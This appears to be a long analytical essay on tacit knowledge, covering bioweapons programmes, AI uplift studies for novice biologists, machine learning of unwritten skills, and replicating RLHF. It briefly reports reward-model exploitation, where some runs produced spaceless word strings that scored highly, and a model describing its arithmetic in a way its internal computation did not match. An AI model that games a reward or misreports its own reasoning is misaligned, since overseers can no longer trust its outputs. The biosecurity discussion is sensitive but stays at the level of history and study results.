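Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argue that published methods and trained staff were not enough for past weapons programmes. Vogel's book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* is mainly about the American analysts who assess the threat. Georgia Tech's event notice for the book lists its cases as the Soviet anthrax weapon, Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories and two experiments with synthetic genomes. According to Patel's write-up of her October 2013 talk, Vogel thinks analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that people need to use it. In an earlier article, *Bioweapons proliferation*, she warned that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were too crude to base policy on.

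Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She spent two years doing fieldwork in Kazakhstan and interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, which includes her reply.

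Ouagrham-Gormley's best example, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce. She recounts that the plant received detailed protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. The effort took five years. The plant apparently spent three of those years adapting the method to its equipment, staff and surroundings, and the result still differed from the original.

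The plant had documents, samples, trained staff and the support of a superpower, yet it still needed a visit. That is better evidence of missing know-how than most of the atomic bomb programmes provide. But missing know-how doesn't account for all five years. Nobody had adapted the method before, so the visitors could not have told the staff how to do it, and most of the delay looks like ordinary research.

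In 2011 and 2012, two teams wanted to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu, and American officials feared that terrorists could repeat them from the articles. A Belfer Center policy brief finds that the government's advisory board could not assess the tacit knowledge behind the experiments. Ouagrham-Gormley points out that one of the teams spent ten years preparing and four years on the research, which it described in eight pages. The article left out a lot, but repeating the work might take less time, because the original team also had to find out what would work.

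### What held the programmes back

In the 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles, along with the organization of the work, its management and its social environment. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes suffer most because they restrict the spread of knowledge. A team that lacks a skill needs practice or a teacher, whereas a badly managed team may have the skill but be unable to use it. Secrecy can stop one team from learning what another already knows, and staff turnover removes people who have that knowledge.

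The Soviet programme seems to have suffered more from management and secrecy than from a lack of skill. The country had a long history of relevant research, and the programme reportedly produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. But according to Eden and colleagues, the government divided the work among distant facilities, and progress at one often didn't benefit the others. The KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. Staff concentrated on following the correct procedure, and some faked their results.

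After signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that over the next twenty years the programme failed to produce weapons from genetically engineered agents, despite enormous spending. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist who reviewed the book, thinks such a dysfunctional programme is a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. He is right, and the failure is also a poor test of tacit knowledge, because a well-run programme might also have failed at something so new.

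In Iraq, staff turnover caused more of the damage. Hymans, another reviewer, says the biological programme began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime soon replaced the scientists with loyal Ba'ath Party members. Those who remained worked in secrecy and under the threat of violence. The programme lacked expertise, as Iraq's nuclear programme had, but the regime had caused much of the shortage.

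Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. It had many of Iraq's problems without a state's resources. Philip Egert attributes some of its failures to tacit knowledge that the group lost when it moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. If the same people made the move, they kept their hands-on skill, and the interruption and the unfamiliar site are more likely causes.

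The other two programmes show that freedom from political interference was not enough for success. The American one had capable scientists, but it was poorly coordinated, repeatedly reorganized and given low priority, and it never produced a weapon that suited the armed forces. South Africa's leaders left their programme alone, and its director, Wouter Basson, exploited this to divert its resources for personal gain. His conduct is a problem for Hymans's view that scientists do good work when rulers let them organize it themselves.

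Montgomery would have liked a table comparing the five programmes on every factor in the book. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a table might oversimplify the factors' complex interactions. That may be true, but with about eight factors and only five programmes, her theory could explain almost any outcome. Her history shows that weapons programmes can fail despite good documents and plenty of equipment, but not how much of the failure came from missing skill.

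Hymans also complains that Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't define success clearly enough. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and he thinks the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ouagrham-Gormley answers that this was an accident involving an unfinished product. She defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and by that standard only the American and Soviet programmes succeeded. Her definition is reasonable, but Hymans has a point, because a programme can fall short of it and still be very dangerous.

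### Whether new tools remove the need for skill

Much of this history predates modern kits, commercial DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. The New Atlantis (2011) describes the disagreement over what such tools change. Sceptics say that assembling a whole genome takes tacit knowledge acquired only through years in the laboratory. Others expect "de-skilling", in which the work gradually requires less tacit knowledge until non-experts can do it. The history of PCR shows that this can happen to a single technique.

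In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) complain that discussions of weapons programmes often neglect tacit knowledge, but also argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of it. Nature (2014) contrasts their argument with the uninvention of nuclear weapons, because in biology more and more people have access to the tacit knowledge they need.

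De-skilling removes the need for a skill, as a kit does, whereas wider access makes the skill easier to acquire, for example through videos or a larger number of trained biologists. Kits tend to appear where many laboratories will pay for them, so de-skilling should go furthest in the techniques that a weapons programme shares with ordinary research, and less far in the later stages, which have little or no civilian market. Ouagrham-Gormley emphasizes those later stages, each of which requires different expertise.

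She also points out that people have predicted de-skilling with every new technology since the 1980s. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't prove that the latest prediction is wrong. Lynn Eden notes in the roundtable that the book doesn't discuss the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which appeared as Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing the book, and asks whether the book's argument will still hold.

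Exaggerating how easy biological weapons are to make could be dangerous. Egert repeats a remark by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, that the group became interested in them because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce.

### The RAND paper

A language model can answer a beginner's questions, which a kit or a protocol can't. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this makes existing safety assessments too optimistic. They attribute this optimism to inadequate tests and the assumption that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.

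*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post on the paper, explains that by "tacit knowledge" Brent and McKelvey mean knowledge that people can't easily articulate, so it is no longer tacit once somebody has put it into words. They divide what others call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that a model might be able to explain each one.

Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training, who learned enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques biologists use with animal viruses. They also talked with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus.

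Breivik's case refutes the idea that difficult laboratory work always requires an apprenticeship. But his notes describe repeated troubleshooting and choices that depended on circumstances, so he seems to have built up the skill by himself, as Stephen Turner would expect of any learner. Brent and McKelvey also chose a man who succeeded, so we can't tell from his case how many others tried and gave up, and he worked with chemicals rather than living organisms.

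The conversations with the models are weaker evidence, because accurate advice is useful only to a person who can follow it. Ouagrham-Gormley makes this objection in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, arguing that a beginner can't tell which of a model's instructions are wrong and that even correct ones don't confer skill. She also accuses analysts of reducing tacit knowledge to tips that an expert could easily put into words.

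The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey's argument is most convincing for relational knowledge, while Ouagrham-Gormley is more concerned with somatic and collective knowledge. An experiment could test how far good advice can take a beginner who lacks somatic and collective knowledge.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such an experiment between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

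An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The participants worked alone on five tasks representing steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome measure was success in three of them: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The researchers gave the participants safety training and an objective for each task, but no protocol or instruction in using the equipment. The participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask other people for help, but could try each task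 as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three main tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The difference in the main outcome could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.759). The models may have helped with cell culture, where the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the initial pipetting exercise, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models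 reached the step.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, although the analysis gave an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is more tentative than the main result.

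The completion rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models would complete the three main tasks. The actual results were so close that two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

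Ninety-four per cent of the participants failed to complete the main tasks, with or without a model. This fits Ouagrham-Gormley's view that information is not enough, at least for most beginners in eight weeks. But five people in the internet-only group succeeded, and more than half of that group managed cell culture. The researchers had expected that task to be hard, because biologists usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye.

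Participants had more trouble with molecular cloning than expected, partly because they lacked bench skill and partly because the models often gave them incorrect explicit information about which DNA sequences and reagents to use. The trial would have needed a third group, taught by an experienced technician, to show how much tacit knowledge mattered. If most of that group had also failed, that would have suggested eight weeks was too short.

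Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video can show how somebody holds an instrument or what healthy cells look like, so it may convey some of what Collins called ostensive knowledge without personal contact. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

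Even the participants who finished did not show that they could carry out a whole project, because the researchers had provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate. However, the models date from mid-2025, and people with newer models or more practice with them might do better. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

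### What a written test can measure

Testing a model with written questions costs much less than running an eight-week trial. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on tests of this general kind.

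People disagree about what such scores mean. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), an earlier set of questions, treats the knowledge needed to troubleshoot experiments as a type of tacit knowledge that a written test can cover. Beam, a language model, ranks among the best on the virology test's questions without images, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) more cautiously describes that test as a measure of practical virology knowledge and not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

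A question with a written answer can test only knowledge that somebody has put into words, so the Virology Capabilities Test measures at most relational knowledge, such as the advice that experts give one another but rarely publish. Such advice is still valuable. One remark of this kind would have spared a British laboratory its trouble with the laser's electrodes, and a beginner can now get many of them from a model without knowing an expert.

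But like the visitors to the laser laboratories, a beginner with a language model has to know what to ask. In a written test, an expert has already noticed that something is wrong and chosen the relevant details, whereas a beginner at the bench has to do both and then judge whether the answer makes sense. The questions with images come closer to laboratory work, but somebody had to know what to photograph. In the trial, 40 per cent of the people with language models never uploaded a picture.

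## Whether machine learning captures what experts cannot put into words

Unlike a written virology test, machine learning may not need experts to put their knowledge into words, because a system can learn from records of what they did. If this works, a computer might learn a skill that no document could convey and pass it on to people who never met the expert.

### Polanyi's paradox

David Autor named the problem in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer writing a program by hand has to state every step the computer will follow. Bookkeepers could supply those steps, so computers took over much of their work. But people who break an egg on the edge of a bowl, identify a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph don't know what rules they follow, so they can't explain them to a programmer. Autor used this to explain why computers had replaced many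 clerks and factory workers but fewer cleaners and managers.

Even recognizing a chair is hard to reduce to rules. A program that looks for four legs, a seat and a back will miss an office chair on a pedestal, and a looser rule will accept a small table.

*The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes the "expert systems" of the 1980s, for which programmers wrote hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with experts. These systems helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans, but had limited commercial success. Cost may be part of the reason, as Cowan and colleagues would have predicted, since somebody had to write all the rules and keep them up to date.

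Autor thought engineers could get round the paradox either by simplifying a machine's surroundings until it needed little judgement, as they do in a warehouse laid out for robots, or by letting the machine learn from examples. In 2014 he reported that researchers disagreed about how much the second approach would achieve.

### Learning from examples

Suppose a bakery wants a camera to reject bad loaves, and its master baker can judge a loaf but not explain the judgement.

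1. The baker looks at 10,000 photographs and marks each loaf good or bad, without giving reasons.
2. A programmer sets up a function f that turns a photograph x into a probability that the loaf is good. The function contains many adjustable numbers, or weights, written together as w.
3. The computer compares the function's outputs with the baker's marks y and adds up the errors:

   L(w) = Σ cᵢ × error(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

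   where cᵢ is how much example i counts, usually 1.
4. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces L, and repeats this many times.
5. The programmer tests the function on photographs that the computer did not use in training.

The programmer has chosen the general form of the function but stated no rule about loaves. Recorded behaviour can replace the baker's marks. In a customer-service chat, for example, x can be the conversation so far and y the words a skilled agent wrote next. Developers train language models in much the same way, by having them predict the next word in huge amounts of text.

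This method needs records of the skill in use. A network trained on photographs of dough cannot learn to judge its smell, and one trained on the first articles about the TEA laser could not learn the length of the leads, because the articles did not include it. Most of the other projects in this history produced few examples. Pendray's comparison of irons used 11 melts, which is very few for training a network without a theory, though enough for a metallurgist who has one.

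Machine learning also needs some measure of success, or the system can only imitate the experts. Tests rarely checked the Livermore designers' rulings about scratched parts, so a network trained on those rulings might learn to repeat the designers' mistakes along with their correct decisions.

Finally, future cases have to resemble the recorded ones. A system trained on loaves from one oven may fail when the bakery changes its flour, and nobody can look up the rule the system learned and check whether it still applies.

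### A tool trained on the best agents

Customer support by text chat meets all three conditions unusually well. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a large American software firm. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small American businesses. A chat took about 40 minutes, mostly spent finding out what was wrong.

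The tool's developers took GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. They gave chats by top performers extra weight, which amounts to a larger c in the formula above. The tool suggested replies during live chats and linked to the firm's technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

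The firm introduced the tool mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. It had a limited budget and only two trainers, so members of the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences to estimate the tool's effect:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β AIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of problems that agent i solved per hour in month t. The term α accounts for the agent's usual performance, δ for conditions that affected everyone that month, and X for time in the job. AI is 1 if the agent had the tool and 0 if not, so β is the gain from having it. The unexplained remainder is ε. The estimate of β is sound if the performance of agents with and without the tool would have changed similarly over time had none of them had it.

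Agents solved 1.97 problems an hour before they got the tool, which raised that rate by 0.30, or 15 per cent. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth showed no measurable gain in speed, and they solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. New agents reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months with the tool, compared with eight to ten months without it.

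We would expect this pattern if the tool gave novices what the best agents already knew. But novices would also gain most from quick links to documents or from help with their English, and their English did improve. More direct evidence comes from the agents' writing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats before and after the tool arrived and found signs that less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones.

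The tool also failed occasionally, so the researchers could see what agents had learned. During these failures, agents who had used it still finished chats faster than before it was introduced, and the improvement was larger the longer they had used it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were few failures and the chats during them may have been unusual.

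Much of what the agents learned could have been put into words. Top agents ask more questions before they propose a solution, and a manager could tell a novice to do the same. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, managers often told agents to shorten their chats without explaining how. To that extent the tool passed on relational tacit knowledge that nobody had bothered to share. Knowing when to ask, and how to calm a particular customer, is closer to a skill that takes practice. The study can't separate these two kinds of knowledge, but it does show that a machine could pass them on without anyone separating them first.

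The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by about 14 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the most common ones. It made no suggestions on topics with too few past examples, so new problems still depended on people. Over time, the best agents copied more of the tool's suggestions, even though their work got slightly worse. If they stop writing original answers, later versions will have less to learn from. The researchers found no such decline during the study, which covered only the first months.

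Agents elsewhere also seem to value such tools mainly for speed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of an assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a survey in which 77 per cent of customer-service agents agreed that the assistant made them faster, but only 64 per cent agreed that its suggestions were good.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

A tool that brings novices up to standard quickly could make employers want more of them, or could be a step towards replacing them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The number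 of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and courses, and complements tacit knowledge, which comes with experience. Graduates start work with mostly codified knowledge. To test their hypothesis, the researchers scored each occupation's need for codified knowledge mainly by the education it requires, and its need for tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

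The codified result is hard to interpret because it stops being statistically significant once the analysis controls for the share of graduates in an occupation. The measure largely reflects education, so it can't be used to separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. The tacit result remains significant with this control, but jobs that require experience might have grown for other reasons.

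The suggestion also does not fit easily with the customer-support study, in which the tool gave novices some of the benefits of experience but helped experienced agents little. Both could be right if AI replaces experience only where the work leaves a record. Support agents type everything they do, whereas a sales manager's dealings with a difficult client may leave almost no record. On this view, experienced workers' job security depends partly on how much of their work their employers record.

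Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer a rival explanation. Many exposed jobs are also easy to do from home, and when they allowed for remote work, the link between AI and employment became much weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same and other adjustments with the payroll data. These are their estimates of how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth:

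| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work, Lambert and Schindler's measure | 15.2 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work and share of graduates together | 8.0 |

Remote work makes little difference here. The gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and defined junior staff by role rather than age, which may explain why the two teams disagree.

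If remote work turns out to matter, tacit knowledge may be the reason. New employees learn by sitting near people who know the job, and an employer whose experienced staff are at home may find that training novices is not worthwhile. Collins told Physics Today in 2021 that video meetings work reasonably well as long as the people already know one another, but new employees do not yet know their colleagues.

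None of these comparisons proves that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT, although they have since fallen to about 17 points below their 2018–19 level. A national survey found a much smaller gap of about 2 points by 2024, which could have been due to chance.

### Collins on machines and society

Collins thought that there was some knowledge a machine could not learn from records, however many it had. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) he argued that no computer would become fluent in a human language, or pass a severe Turing test, unless it was fully embedded in human society. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Collins reasoned that the meanings of words and the rules of good behaviour belong to a community and keep changing, so only someone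 who lives in it can keep up.

This now looks wrong as a claim about fluency, because language models learned to write fluently from text, without a childhood or neighbours. Even the support tool, built on a model from 2020, learned some social conventions. An agent has to reassure customers without patronizing them, and what American shopkeepers find patronizing is a convention of the kind that Collins calls collective. After the tool arrived, customers were politer to agents and asked for a supervisor less often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks, many of which presumably depend on a profession's idea of good work.

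Collins's own work gives a reason to expect this. He spent decades talking to gravitational-wave physicists without doing physics himself, and in a 2006 test most of the physicists who judged his written answers could not tell them from a real physicist's. If conversation alone can teach somebody the language of a field, a machine trained on enough conversation might learn a good deal too. Collins could answer that he talked with the physicists in person, while a model learns only from records.

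In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepted that language models had improved startlingly but argued that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. He noted that the models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and that companies have to add acceptable behaviour afterwards. The false statements are weak evidence for his view, because people who grew up in a society also bluff. He also allowed that future systems might acquire something equivalent to an upbringing, which makes his later position less absolute than his earlier one.

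His argument is stronger for knowledge that a community is still forming. Nobody had published the Glasgow physicists' reasons for trusting Moscow's sapphire values, so a language model trained on the literature would have had no access to them. An AI system that worked in the laboratory and watched Checkhov's predictions come true might have formed the same judgement. It may not have needed to be a member of society to do so.

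Collins's critics should concede that machines also depend on communities. People wrote the training text, rated the agents and decided what counted as a solved problem. A model can reproduce a community's standards after the community has applied them many times, but if the standards change, somebody has to supply new examples.

### Capturing a skill without explaining it

Once a network has learned a skill, its owner can copy the weights exactly and send them to a stranger, who can use them without meeting the expert. In this respect the weights resemble explicit knowledge, but nobody can read them as instructions. The bakery's camera might judge loaves as well as the master baker without helping the bakery explain what makes a loaf good. This is black-boxing, except that the engineers who built the first PCR machines understood the procedure they were automating.

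If the support firm's experienced agents all left, the tool would still suggest their kind of answer, but it would not state their reasons, so a newcomer could not check them. Terrier at least returns documents that a person can read. Asking a language model to explain its answer is not a reliable solution, because the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is doing from its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. Polanyi's cyclist is in a similar position,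 except that here the researchers could check the account against the model's internal activity. They reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing.

Researchers have also taught people some of what AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned about chess by playing against itself, without human examples. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that seemed to be missing from human games, and chose positions in which each pattern affected the best move. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions and then did better on new ones. The study had only four players, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers taught by example, without having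 to put the patterns into words, so the grandmasters may have acquired another skill they can't fully explain.

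## How much of AI alignment practice is unwritten craft

The people who train neural networks also have skills they may not be able to explain. Some work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits that their developers or users intend. They collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train models on those judgements. They write evaluations, which test a model for faults such as deception, and they study what happens inside the model. They also have to judge whether a good result is real.

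Almost all AI alignment work happens on computers, so it should be easier to copy than a laser or a weld. A program records every setting, including those its author never thought about, and a stranger can run an identical copy. But many developers publish a paper without the program, or publish neither.

### How a model learns from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that another model, trained on human preferences, scores highly. For example, the task might be to summarize internet forum posts.

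1. Engineers train a language model to imitate summaries that people wrote.
2. People compare pairs of machine-written summaries. The engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred summary a higher score. For a post x, a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected one y₂, training reduces

   loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

   where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is 0.31 if the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.
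3. The language model writes new summaries, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts its weights to increase

   reward = r(x, y) − β × KL

   where KL measures how far the model has moved from its state after the first step, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human preferences. If the language model drifts far enough, it can produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

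### Reproducing OpenAI's summarizer

In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to summarize Reddit posts, and found that larger models did better. In 2024 Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced that trend with a different family of models. Their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, lists 25 implementation details, many of which a reader of the original paper could easily have missed.

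Whether the model learns to stop depends on how engineers pad its training texts. The texts have to be the same length, so engineers fill up the short ones with padding, which the training program ignores. Many engineers use the same marker for padding as for the end of a text, so the program ignores the end marker too, and the model's summaries run on. Huang and colleagues used separate markers. The problem takes only a sentence to explain, but an engineer who doesn't know about it sees only that the model rambles.

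Unfinished summaries caused another problem. The reward model had learned to give a score only at the end marker, so its score for a summary without one was meaningless. Huang and colleagues noticed that the summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended within 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). From this and OpenAI's code, they inferred that the original team had probably given every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1, as an earlier project had done. Like visitors to a laser laboratory, they were examining a working example, but they didn't need an invitation because OpenAI had released the model.

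They also switched off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training. PPO depends on the ratio

probability of the text under the updated model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

which should be exactly 1 before the first update. With dropout on, the same model gives a different probability each time, so the ratio is wrong from the start. Earlier projects had turned dropout off for this kind of training, and the team followed them.

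The paper and the code give different figures for the spread of the reward model's starting weights, which are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. For a network of width d, the paper's figure is 1/(d + 1) and the code's is 1/√(d + 1). Huang and colleagues called the paper's figure a minor typo and followed the code, but both figures may be correct. Statisticians usually describe a bell curve by its variance, while programming functions usually take the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A reader who typed the paper's figure into such a function would get starting weights about 45 times too small if d were 2,048. If both figures are correct, nobody made a mistake, and the trouble was what Collins calls mismatched saliences.

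The original researchers had trained on a million summaries but had only 116,722 posts in the training set, so Huang and colleagues made an "educated guess" that they had gone through the posts about 8.6 times.

The replication worked. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model acting as judge, preferred the largest model's summaries to human ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. Two runs of the smallest model earned higher rewards than the others and would have looked best to anyone who checked only the reward, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers read the output, they found long strings of words with no spaces between them.

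The RLHF team mentions only Hugging Face, which supplied the computers, in its acknowledgements, so it apparently managed without help from OpenAI's researchers. But besides the paper, the team had the original data, a trained model and published code, which gave it much of the help that the laser builders got from a visit.

All the details above fit into a sentence or a line of code, so the missing knowledge was relational. The team reported few tests that changed only one detail, so it is less clear how many of the 25 were necessary. Some may be like the dams inside the early F-1 injectors, which engineers later found they could remove.

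### What developers have written down since

This replication is now mostly of historical interest. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or PPO, so several of the traps no longer exist. But Huang and colleagues found that DPO was worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting which summary people would prefer, and they could only suggest possible reasons.

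Open recipes have also become much fuller. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with their training data, code and intermediate versions. A newcomer can look up how such a recipe handles padding without asking anybody. But a list of final settings has the same gap that Collins noticed in papers on sapphire. It leaves out how many attempts failed first and which settings the team would change for a larger model.

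*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tests whether a fuller package of research material, designed for AI agents to read, makes results easier to reproduce. On 150 tasks drawn from 15 papers, agents with the package did better on 8 papers, equally well on 5 and worse on 2. This is modest support, because chance alone would produce at least 8 wins in the 10 papers that weren't ties about one time in twenty.

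### PaperBench

In *PaperBench*, OpenAI researchers Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested how much AI agents can rebuild from a paper without its code. They chose 20 prominent papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. An agent had to write all the code for a paper's experiments without looking at the authors' code. The researchers then ran the agent's program on a fresh machine, so that it could not simply print the published numbers.

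One of each paper's authors helped draw up a tree of requirements for it. Another language model marked each of the smallest requirements as met or not, and each larger requirement's score was the weighted average of the scores below it. The 20 trees had 8,316 smallest requirements in total.

The best model in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. Scores depended heavily on how the researchers ran the models. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent at first, but 24.4 per cent when they stopped it from finishing early and told it to work in small steps.

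Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1. The model was ahead in the early hours, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. Taking the best of three attempts somewhat overstates how well the humans typically did.

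The papers were among the best at the conference, but the researchers still prepared an addendum to each one, with clarifications from its authors, and gave it to both the humans and the agents. PaperBench therefore tests what somebody can do with a paper and some answers from its authors. That is closer to the situation of a laser builder who could telephone the source laboratory than to that of one who had only the journals.

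Scores have since risen a long way. Alibaba's Qwen team reported a score of 93 for Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba (2026) launched on 3 August. The Decoder notes that the figure comes from the company's own tests and that nobody had independently verified it. The 20 papers are also two years old, and code for almost all of them is online, so a recent model may have seen the answers in training, a risk Starace and colleagues had warned about.

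If the score is even roughly right, most of what these papers and their addenda leave out is conventional enough for a model to fill in from other people's code. Other fields are harder. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks across 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59 per cent of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13 of the tasks. The agents could often build and run a plausible model, but were weakest at checking whether the result was right.

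### Agents with a score to improve

Reproducing a result is easier to judge than finding a new one, because the answer is already known. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a task between the two. The agents had to invent ways to train a known fault out of a model, and public benchmarks measured their success.

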